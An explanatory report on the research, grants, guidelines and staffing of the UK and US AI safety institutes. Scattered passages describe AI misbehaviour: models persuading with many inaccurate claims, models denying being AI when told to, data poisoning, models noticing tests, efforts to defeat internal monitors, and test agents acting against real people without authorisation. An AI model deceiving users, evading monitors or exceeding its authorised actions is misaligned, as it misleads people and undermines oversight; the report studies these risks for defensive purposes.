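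In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive using a statistical model, the AI shifted opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making more and more claims may simply run out of reliable facts.

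These effects are large, but people were paid to take part in the experiments. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon doubts that people would engage with a chatbot the same way outside a study, and notes that political messages compete for scarce attention. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Their results are better evidence of how much AI can persuade someone who sits through a conversation than of how it will affect an election.

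A follow-up in June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research their topics. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, the gap between it and the coached debaters vanished, which supports the idea that AI wins by supplying more information faster. In a last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so its advantage was not limited to ratings on a scale. The experiment does not show how many people would choose to have such a conversation.

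### RealityTest

Persuasion by AI may matter more if people do not know they are talking to a machine. *RealityTest* (2026), which the UK institute published in June, measures whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law already require such disclosure in some form.

The researchers first surveyed 503 people in Britain. About 63% had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The team then described situations such as a chat with a bank or a match on a dating site to 784 people in 49 countries, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The 3,152 written and spoken replies were in five languages. Only 31% asked directly, with questions like "Are you an AI?" Others asked about the speaker's life, proposed a video call, or tried a trick such as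 demanding a recipe. More than a third did not really probe.

For the main test, the researchers used only the direct questions. They gave 17 text models and 6 speech models a role, such as customer service agent, and had another AI model grade the answers. Depending on the model, text models disclosed that they were AI 8% to 92% of the time, and speech models 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 86%, compared with 13% for its older GPT-4o. All the Google models were near the bottom.

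The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, more than the choice of model, which accounted for 18% and 10%. Anyone who writes tests, including the institute, therefore has reason to choose questions carefully. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, relied on a small set of artificial English questions. Real people's questions turned out to be far more varied than machine-written ones.

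The team also tested the best-performing models with extra instructions. Adding "Never say you are AI" cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90%, when it had no role to play, to below 5%. A score on this benchmark therefore reflects both a model's default behavior and how readily it follows a business's instructions to stay in character. If disclosure depends heavily on those instructions, rules that apply only to developers would not cover the businesses that write them.

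The benchmark is limited because its situations come from British reports and English-language forum threads, and its headline figures cover only direct questions, which should be the easiest case. The institute has released the written questions and the code, so others can test new models or try the indirect questions. It shares the voice recordings only with researchers who apply for access.

### Other studies and research partnerships

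Much of UK AISI's other research concerns safeguards and control. In October 2025 it published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The work suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. A study a year later found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that someone might be able to undo it by training the model further.

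Some projects need a company's cooperation. By July 2026 the institute had a team trying to defeat the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems. Under a research agreement, the institute and Google DeepMind share data, publish jointly and study questions such as whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows what it is doing. In 2026 the institute also announced partnerships with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and with ElevenLabs on the risks of AI voices.

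The US centre has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on privacy-preserving evaluation, which aims to keep both the test and the model confidential. An institute may not want to show a developer its test questions, because they could end up in training data or reveal sensitive knowledge, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. One solution is to run the test inside sealed hardware that releases only the score. If this works well enough for frontier models, it could remove one reason for developers to refuse access.

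### How the grants work

The UK institute has run three main grant schemes:

- The Systemic Safety Grants support research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI-related failures. The institute announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each in April 2025, as described in AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.
- The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on AI security and safety.
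- The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, is much larger. It pays for alignment research, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million.

The Alignment Project started with a little over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian institutes, two British public research funders and several philanthropic groups. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR put in $1 million, which supports four projects in Canada at up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

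The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. A staff member helped each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won funding, so most rejections came at the shortlisting stage. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) allowed just one week for that stage. This is a short time to judge hundreds of proposals in fields as different as economics and learning theory, though the institute may have taken longer. It had planned to decide by mid-November and announced the winners in February.

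Winners receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers but could be difficult for a small non-profit without reserves. The institute can also give winners computing power and an in-house researcher to discuss the work with.

The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and both communicate in plain language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to questions of AI control, such as what an AI system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

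It is too early to judge the scheme by its results, but papers have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which concerns attempts to instil good behaviour partway through a model's training, acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project. *Mechanism design for alignment and control*, which Bergemann and Morris wrote with Andrew Koh, came out in September 2026, and its title closely matches that of their funded project. The institute also supports work with computing power alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) states that the study was possible only because the institute provided access to Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer.

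In February, the institute expected to open a second round of the scheme in the summer. It has since said on its project page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it promises other academic grants. One round of funding can start a project, but researchers considering a move into the field need some confidence that there will be another.

### The International AI Safety Report

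The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to set out what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well the available protections work. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the UK institute's secretariat organises the writing and review, with Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The writers' control makes it harder for any one government to water down the text, but it also lets a government send a representative to the panel without accepting the conclusions.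 The report does not recommend particular policies.

A review of this kind, unlike a new experiment, can show a minister which points are really in dispute when one expert predicts disaster and another dismisses the idea. Such reviews are slow to produce, and evidence about AI capabilities can be out of date within months, so the team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025 rather than wait for the next full edition.

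The institute staffs a report that Bengio chairs and runs a fund that supports his non-profit. Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety, but it is a reason for the institute to be open about how it chooses projects.

### Should a government body do this research?

The best argument for research inside government is access. An institute can use sensitive information from other agencies. It can also study unreleased models and internal safeguards at several competing developers, as in the tests of companies' internal monitors. A university would struggle to arrange such studies, and no developer would let a rival do them.

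The persuasion experiments and *RealityTest* did not depend on that kind of access. They used open models and commercial products, so a university with enough money could have run them. Money is a real obstacle, though. In the follow-up on persuasion, preparation alone would have cost over £13,000, with 56 debaters each paid £30 an hour for eight hours. Developers could easily afford such trials, but they have less reason to publish unflattering results about their own products, and readers would rightly be wary of their results about a competitor's products. The UK institute published Google's poor results in *RealityTest* six months after announcing its partnership with Google DeepMind, which is modest evidence that it can work with a company and still publish results that embarrass it.

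Critics can reply that an institute competes with universities and non-profits for a small number of qualified researchers. The UK institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, some of them from Oxford and from leading developers. If they would have done equally good safety research where they were, the public has paid to move them. This worry seems strongest for senior AI safety specialists. It is weaker where people hold two posts, as Kobi Hackenburg and several co-authors do at Oxford and the institute, or where a grant draws in an economist or physicist who was working on something else. The Alignment Project turned away more than 700 applications, which suggests that money was scarcer than willing researchers, although we do not know how many of the proposals were good.

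A separate objection to the institute acting as a funder is that Britain already has public bodies that award research grants, and private donors spend heavily on AI safety. When the Alignment Project launched, a short forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, remarked that £15 million did not seem huge and was presumably less than one large foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent on the field each year. The foundation also helped to pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, and it supports the group behind the paper on neologisms. In cases like these it is hard to tell what the institute's contribution added. The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants have an incentive to say that theirs qualifies.

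The institute's main advantage as a funder is probably its staff, who understand the technical problems well enough to help shape proposals and may use the results in their own work. Research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a less capable judge decides, shows some sign of this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a study funded through the Australian institute, builds on several papers co-written by Geoffrey Irving, who joined the UK institute as chief scientist. A general research council would find it hard to offer that kind of expertise, but it could use the institute's staff as advisers and have its own experienced grant administrators handle the payments. On present evidence, the case for in-house research that relies on privileged access is much stronger than the case for a separate grant programme.

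## What guidelines have the institutes written, and who uses them?

The institutes can test only a fraction of the AI models that companies release, so they also write guidelines for the people who build and test the rest. The US institute follows a more formal process because it is part of NIST, which has published technical guidance for decades. The UK institute publishes its advice less formally and has put more of its effort into software.

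### How NIST makes a guideline, and why it binds nobody

NIST staff write a draft, often after a workshop or a public request for information, and publish it for comment. Comment periods for the documents below have lasted roughly 45 to 90 days. Companies, academics and advocacy groups send comments, and NIST then revises the text and either issues a final version or asks for comments again.

Comments on a draft can change an institute's guidelines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. That September, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research and policy, supported the draft but asked for similar guidance for other companies in the supply chain. When NIST announced a second draft in January 2025, it pointed to new material for those companies. The Center for AI Policy,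 an advocacy group, also found changes that matched its earlier requests (*Comment on AISI's Second Draft*, 2025). Several groups may have asked for the same things, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The US institute said it did not plan to publish the comments on a later document, AI 800-2, which makes their influence harder to trace.

NIST is not a regulator, and companies face no penalty for ignoring its guidelines. But a company may still adopt a guideline as internal policy, or a government buyer may require suppliers to follow it. A standards body may turn it into a formal standard that contracts can refer to. Legislators can write it into law, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though voluntary guidance rarely settles that question alone.

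### Managing misuse: AI 800-1

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), concerns people who deliberately use powerful models to cause harm, for example by building weapons or attacking computer systems. It covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do. The institute sets seven objectives for a developer:

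1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

The draft also describes what other companies can do. For instance, cloud providers can help protect a model's parameters from theft, and app stores can set terms of service and report evidence of misuse. Appendices apply the guidelines to cyber-attacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

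The institute acknowledges that testers often cannot imitate real attackers safely or ethically, and that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. It also acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. Developers may therefore meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate". That seems reasonable given the state of the science, but it means two developers could do very different amounts of work and both say they follow AI 800-1.

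The document also leaves out accidents, and models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, said guidance on both is needed in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

The US institute wrote AI 800-1 partly to carry out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 appeared, and work on the document seems to have stopped at that draft. In a March 2026 presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1.

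### Benchmarks and monitoring: AI 800-2 and AI 800-4

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, the cheapest and most common kind of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, which is mainly for technical staff who run tests and also meant to help people who rely on test reports when they buy AI systems. AI 800-3 explains in more depth how to analyze results using statistical models.

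Suppose a hospital wants to choose between two models for summarising patients' notes. If its staff followed the draft's steps of choosing, running and analysing tests, they would first decide what counts as a good summary and check whether any benchmark measures that. They would then run both models under comparable conditions and report the settings and uncertainty along with the scores. If no benchmark fits, the hospital needs another kind of test. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and says it expects to write guidelines for other methods.

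AI 800-4 is about what happens after release. It is final, but it is a report on problems rather than a set of instructions. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples for a bank's chatbot:

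| Category | What the bank might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers are still correct after the developer updates the model |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available at busy times |
| Human factors | Whether customers can understand the answers and see where they come from |
| Security | Whether someone can trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's details |
| Compliance | Whether its advice follows banking rules |
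| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers are better off for using it |

Rao and colleagues note that one reason to monitor models in use is that some can tell when they are being tested. They mostly record gaps, such as poor sharing of information about incidents, and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. They give companies little advice on how to do the monitoring.

### Incidents during training and testing

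NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is much closer to a set of instructions. The US institute wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and released it in October as version 1.0 rather than a draft. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

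The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or security measures. Actions that result from an attacker slipping instructions to the agent do not count as uninstructed, although investigators may need time to tell the two cases apart. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. In 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation run by the UK institute acted against real people and organisations. This was probably an incident under the definition, because the operators had set the agents a test but had not authorised those actions.

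There are ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The preparations are specific. An organisation should:

- give an agent only the access it needs, and tell it clearly what is out of bounds;
- use computing environments that it discards after one use, where possible;
- limit network access to a list of approved destinations and route traffic through a monitored gateway;
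- watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored;
- build a way to stop an agent quickly, and practise using it.

The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. The system under test may therefore probe the defences itself, whereas ordinary security guidance assumes a hostile outsider. After an incident, the organisation should preserve evidence, shut down the activity and check containment before resuming work. It should also coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. All of these steps are voluntary, including notifying the government.

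### Measuring uplift: SP 2400-801

On 24 November 2026, the US institute released SP 2400-801, its draft guidelines for measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. A hypothetical study illustrates why evaluators need guidance on measuring uplift.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people without laboratory training plan a dangerous experiment. It recruits 120 such people and, as a safe substitute, asks them to write instructions for growing a harmless virus. A random half can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Experts who don't know which group wrote which instructions judge whether each set would work. In the model group, 18 of 60 people (30%) wrote instructions the experts judged would work, compared with 9 of 60 (15%) in the internet-only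 group.

The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/60 + 0.15 × 0.85/60), or 7.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 30 points. The model may double people's success rate or barely change it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the developer would need about 120 people in each group, twice as many as it recruited.

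The comparison is also misleading if people in the internet group secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 12 of the 60 did so and succeeded as often as the model group. The success rate without AI would then be about 11% and the true uplift nearly 19 percentage points, so the developer would have underestimated the risk.

People may also refuse to join a study because they do not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of experienced programmers did this when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, was measuring how much AI speeds up their work. Those programmers probably gain the most from AI, so losing them makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents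 at once. Becker and colleagues concluded that their new data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

The hardest choice may be what to give the comparison group. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of institutes, describes uplift as relative to a "status quo", such as the internet. But by late 2026 the status quo includes capable open-weight models. Suppose the developer adds a third group of 60 people who use one of those models, and 15 succeed (25%). The new model adds only 5 points over that group, with a standard error of about 8. Detecting a true 5-point difference would take roughly 1,250 people in each group. So the new model provides 15 points of uplift over the internet, but perhaps none over models that are already public. The smaller figure is more relevant to deciding whether to release this model, and the larger one to how much AI as a whole has changed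 the risk. Reporting only one of them can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

The US institute notes in AI 800-1 that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and even a precise result covers only one of them. If the later steps succeed one time in 50 with or without the model, the overall chance of success in the invented study rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people might try and how much damage they could do, neither of which the study can measure.

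### Agents and federal purchasing

Through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, the US institute is trying to set standards for agents while the technology is still new. NIST says it wants people to be able to adopt agents with confidence, and agents to act securely for their users and work with other systems. The institute also asked for information on agent security and received about 400 submissions. In March 2026 it was planning guidelines on agent security and separate ones on how developers can prevent distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

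The institute has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to support testing at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform that offers AI models to federal agencies. This could give the institute's methods more force, because developers that don't care about guidelines may still want the government as a customer. But the agreement does not require models to pass the tests, and there is no clear public example of a poor result stopping a purchase.

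### The British approach

The UK institute's guidance usually takes the form of research papers and short protocols. In February 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template for developers. Under these principles, developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, and gather evidence that they are good enough. Developers also plan how to reassess the safeguards after release and explain why the evidence and plan are sufficient. The principles cover a narrower subject than AI 800-1 and call more directly for an argument that an outsider could challenge.

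The institute has promoted the same idea through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024 its staff and outside co-authors published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Google DeepMind's safety framework now provides for safety case reviews. The institute can claim at most part of the credit for this, because industries such as nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did, and other AI researchers also recommended them.

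The institute's most widely used guidance is probably Inspect, a piece of software whose users also adopt its way of structuring tests and keeping transcripts. Its use is easier to see than that of a written guideline because evaluators often name the software they ran.

### Where there is evidence of use

Similarities between developers' own safety frameworks and AI 800-1 are weak evidence that the guideline influenced them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the first draft of AI 800-1 came out, and the Federation of American Scientists described that draft as building on industry's initiatives. A company whose policy resembles AI 800-1 may therefore have inspired the guideline rather than followed it. It would be better evidence if a company cited one of the institutes' documents and changed what it did as a result, but clear cases are hard to find.

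The best-documented use is by other institutes. In its July 2026 guide to good practice, NAAIMES refers readers to AI 800-2, a METR protocol and two academic papers for advice on testing agents. NIST has said that an earlier consensus within the network reflected the US institute's work, including AI 800-2. This shows that the draft has readers abroad, but it is weak evidence of use by anyone not already involved, because the US institute belongs to the network.

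Some governments have used NIST's broader AI guidance. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with NIST's risk profile for generative AI. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is older than the US institute. These examples show that voluntary NIST documents can influence laws and other countries' guidelines. That is encouraging for the 800 series, but it is not evidence that the series has had such influence.

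California's law on frontier AI comes closer. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name AI 800-1 or AI 800-2, so developers can decide whether to cite them, and officials can decide whether to ask why a developer has not.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists uplift studies among suitable evaluation methods. The American draft on uplift came out 16 months later, so it cannot have influenced that choice. The draft could still help settle what counts as a good study under the code, if European officials and companies use it.

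To help develop formal standards, NIST is trying a method it calls zero drafts. It writes a thorough preliminary text with public input, then offers it to a standards organisation, which can develop it into a voluntary standard. The first zero draft, a set of templates for documenting AI models and datasets, was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards. It won't be clear whether zero drafts influence formal standards until a standards organisation takes one up.

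NIST has also published a report on how to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, it proposes a "theory of change", which describes each step between a standard and its intended benefits. For AI 800-2, the steps might be that evaluators read it, run better tests and report them more clearly, and buyers then choose more suitable systems. The citation by NAAIMES is evidence for only the first step.

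### Do the guidelines duplicate other work, or come too late?

Critics say institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. One reply, which Iyer takes from the study by Araujo and colleagues, is that some overlap is acceptable because multilateral organisations are often too slow for AI. NIST has also tried to limit the overlap. It says its planned zero draft on testing should fit with the standards of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, and make those standards easier to apply.

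The criticism seems fairest for general subjects such as documentation, which many bodies work on. It is weak for the incident practices, which draw on expertise in intelligence, infrastructure and AI testing that few standards committees could assemble. On testing agents, the US institute overlaps more with non-profits and universities, judging by the reading list from NAAIMES. Its advantage there is its experience of testing frontier models for government, and its guidelines will add much only if they draw on that experience.

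The complaint about speed is harder to answer.

| Document | Subject | First public version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse | July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Benchmarks | January 2026 | First draft |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring | March 2026 | Final report |
| Key practices | Incidents | October 2026 | Version 1.0 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | November 2026 | First draft, open for comment |

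AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years, and no final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared either. AI 800-4 came out about ten months after the last of its workshops, and half of its eight authors had left NIST by then. Models have improved a great deal in that time, but much of the advice should stay useful. Deciding what to measure before choosing a benchmark will be sensible whatever models can do. Evaluators can also use a guideline while it is still a draft, as NAAIMES has done with AI 800-2.

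The incident practices show that the US institute can move faster. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 had more than 400 participants, and the practices followed five months later. Releasing a numbered version and replacing it as methods improve seems to suit this subject better than waiting years for a final text. But outsiders get less chance to correct mistakes before organisations start to rely on the advice, so NIST would need to take comments on each version and revise it promptly.

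## Whom do the institutes train, and what do they teach?

People learn from AI safety institutes by working there, using their software, or joining a fellowship or workshop. Officials can also attend courses or briefings. Nearly all the public evidence about this training comes from Britain, although people presumably also learn from the US centre's workshops on its guidelines.

### Hiring specialists

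The UK institute has probably added most to the government's expertise by hiring people who were already experts. In May 2024 its technical team had just over 30 researchers, according to AISI's *Blog*. By the time of the latest annual report from its parent department, DSIT (2026), the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

The British institute could not have grown this fast under the usual hiring rules. The civil service normally has to fill posts through fair and open competition, but its recruitment regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, and DSIT argued that their skills "could not be found across government".

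The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it approves a type of role in advance rather than each appointment, and sets conditions such as technical and behavioural interviews. The institute then reports whom it has hired. This reporting matters because skipping open competition could make it easier for managers to hire their friends. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make and extended the method to other organisations.

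The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 senior appointments across government, mostly from April to October 2025. The institute made 15 of them, including a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several software engineers. All 15 were temporary, lasting 24 months, and the other 18 were secondments. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name is confidential, so it does not show how much of the institute's workforce is temporary.

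Pay is an obstacle to hiring. Staff below the UK institute's senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do what some call a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An institute advert reposted in ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary.

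Security clearance is a less obvious obstacle. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but according to AISI's *Careers*, the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A foreign specialist may therefore be able to design a test but not discuss it in a classified meeting. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, raises this problem in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* and adds that name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, which are meant to make hiring fairer, can miss people with rare technical skills.

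### Do moves between institutes and developers compromise independence?

Several of the UK institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he writes in *Why I joined AISI*.

Much less information is available about where people go afterwards. Irving has left to start a non-profit that will do alignment research, and remains an adviser to the institute. Wallich now works at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that focuses on AI safety. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went on to work for Anthropic. Neither institute seems to publish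 figures on its leavers, and a few prominent people are a poor guide to where the rest go.

Testers who hope to work for a developer may test its models less strictly. The 24-month contracts could make this worse, because people on them have to think about their next job while they are still testing. Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale cost him a large potential gain, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

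Recruits can also bring a company's assumptions with them even if they have nothing to gain. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. His change of mind is mild evidence that recruits can drop such assumptions after they move, but it also suggests that an institute should not hire only from developers.

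The usual reply, that the expertise is found almost nowhere else, is partly right. Experience of building a frontier model and its safeguards is concentrated in a handful of companies. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, which makes colleagues who have done similar work more valuable. But DSIT's case to the Commission was that government lacked skills, and universities and non-profits have some of them. The institute hires from both, as well as from the intelligence agencies.

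An institute that refused to hire from developers would probably lose more in competence than it gained in independence. One that does hire from them could temporarily bar new recruits from testing their former employer's models, require staff to disclose job talks with developers, and publish where departing staff go. A long ban on joining a developer afterwards would be harder to justify, because specialists already give up a lot of money to work in government. The UK institute has reported weak safeguards in every leading model it has tested, which staff protecting a future employer would be unlikely to do, but outsiders cannot check whether it is equally frank in its unpublished work.

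### What a new evaluator can learn

Anyone who can program in Python can learn the basics of testing from the free documentation for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. AISI's *Tutorial* consists of short worked examples, which someone new to the subject could use roughly as follows:

1. Run a simple benchmark. The first example asks a model questions about computer security, such as how to store passwords, and has an AI model grade the answers. By default the model under test grades itself, so the learner needs to know how to choose a different grader.
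2. Test an agent. The example is a capture-the-flag challenge on an isolated Linux machine. The learner gives the model tools, three attempts and a limit of 30 messages.
3. Write a new scoring rule. In mathematics, 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x are the same answer, but a program that compares text would mark one of them wrong. The example asks a model whether two expressions are equivalent.
4. Run several tasks on several models, and resume the run if something interrupts it.
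5. Check what happened. The learner reads the logs and can have another model search the transcripts for refusals, signs that the model knew it was being tested, or a faulty set-up.

The last step may be the most useful for beginners, because a low score can mean that the model lacked the ability, refused to help, or didn't have a working tool. They can then practise on Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

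None of this teaches someone which dangers to test for or how to run hundreds of agents safely. On 18 June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, an open guide to the second of these problems. In its announcement, AISI notes that teams usually build the supporting systems from scratch and rarely document them. The Playbook divides the work into five layers:

- **Evaluate** covers building tests that others can repeat and that allow fair comparisons between models from different companies.
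- **Isolate** is about containing an agent, with stronger barriers for riskier tests.
- **Connect** deals with the link to the companies that supply the models, including records of use and control of costs.
- **Run** describes the researcher's working platform, including data and computing power.
- **Scale** explains how to use a supercomputer to run the largest open-weight models.

A lone researcher could use one layer, while a government starting an institute could use all five as a plan. For example, a university team testing whether an open-weight model can attack a practice network would need Evaluate to set the task, Isolate to keep the agent off the real internet, and perhaps Scale if the model is too big for the team's machines. The Playbook links to the institute's code where it is public, so the team would not have to write everything itself.

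The Playbook came out before the institute disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests. Anyone who built a test environment from the June version would benefit from also reading the institute's October account of how it has tightened security. The institute has promised to keep the Playbook up to date.

There is good evidence that experts find the software useful. The evaluation group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, dropped its own framework and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on it, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, but they are specific and the organisations could easily contradict them. They are limited evidence about beginners, because Apollo and METR already knew how to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that British testing firms could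 benefit from a pool of people trained on the same software. This is plausible, although nobody seems to have counted how large that pool is.

### Fellowships, academic projects and workshops

The UK institute's closest equivalent to formal teaching is supervised research. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, has a London stream in which six members of the institute's red team act as mentors. According to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, fellows choose from a set of projects, such as automating attacks on safeguards or studying data poisoning, and have contact with the team at least weekly. They get help defining a project and then considerable freedom in how to pursue it. One of the six mentors is a former MATS fellow, so the programme can lead to a career at the institute, though one case does not show how often it does.

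AISI has also advertised a six-month *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence* in the team that studies AI's influence on people. The package is £65,000, including a technical allowance of £27,850. AISI says the post suits recent master's graduates or early doctoral students, but it asks for strong coding, advanced statistics and experience of running experiments with human participants. Like the MATS stream, the residency mostly helps people who are already nearly specialists.

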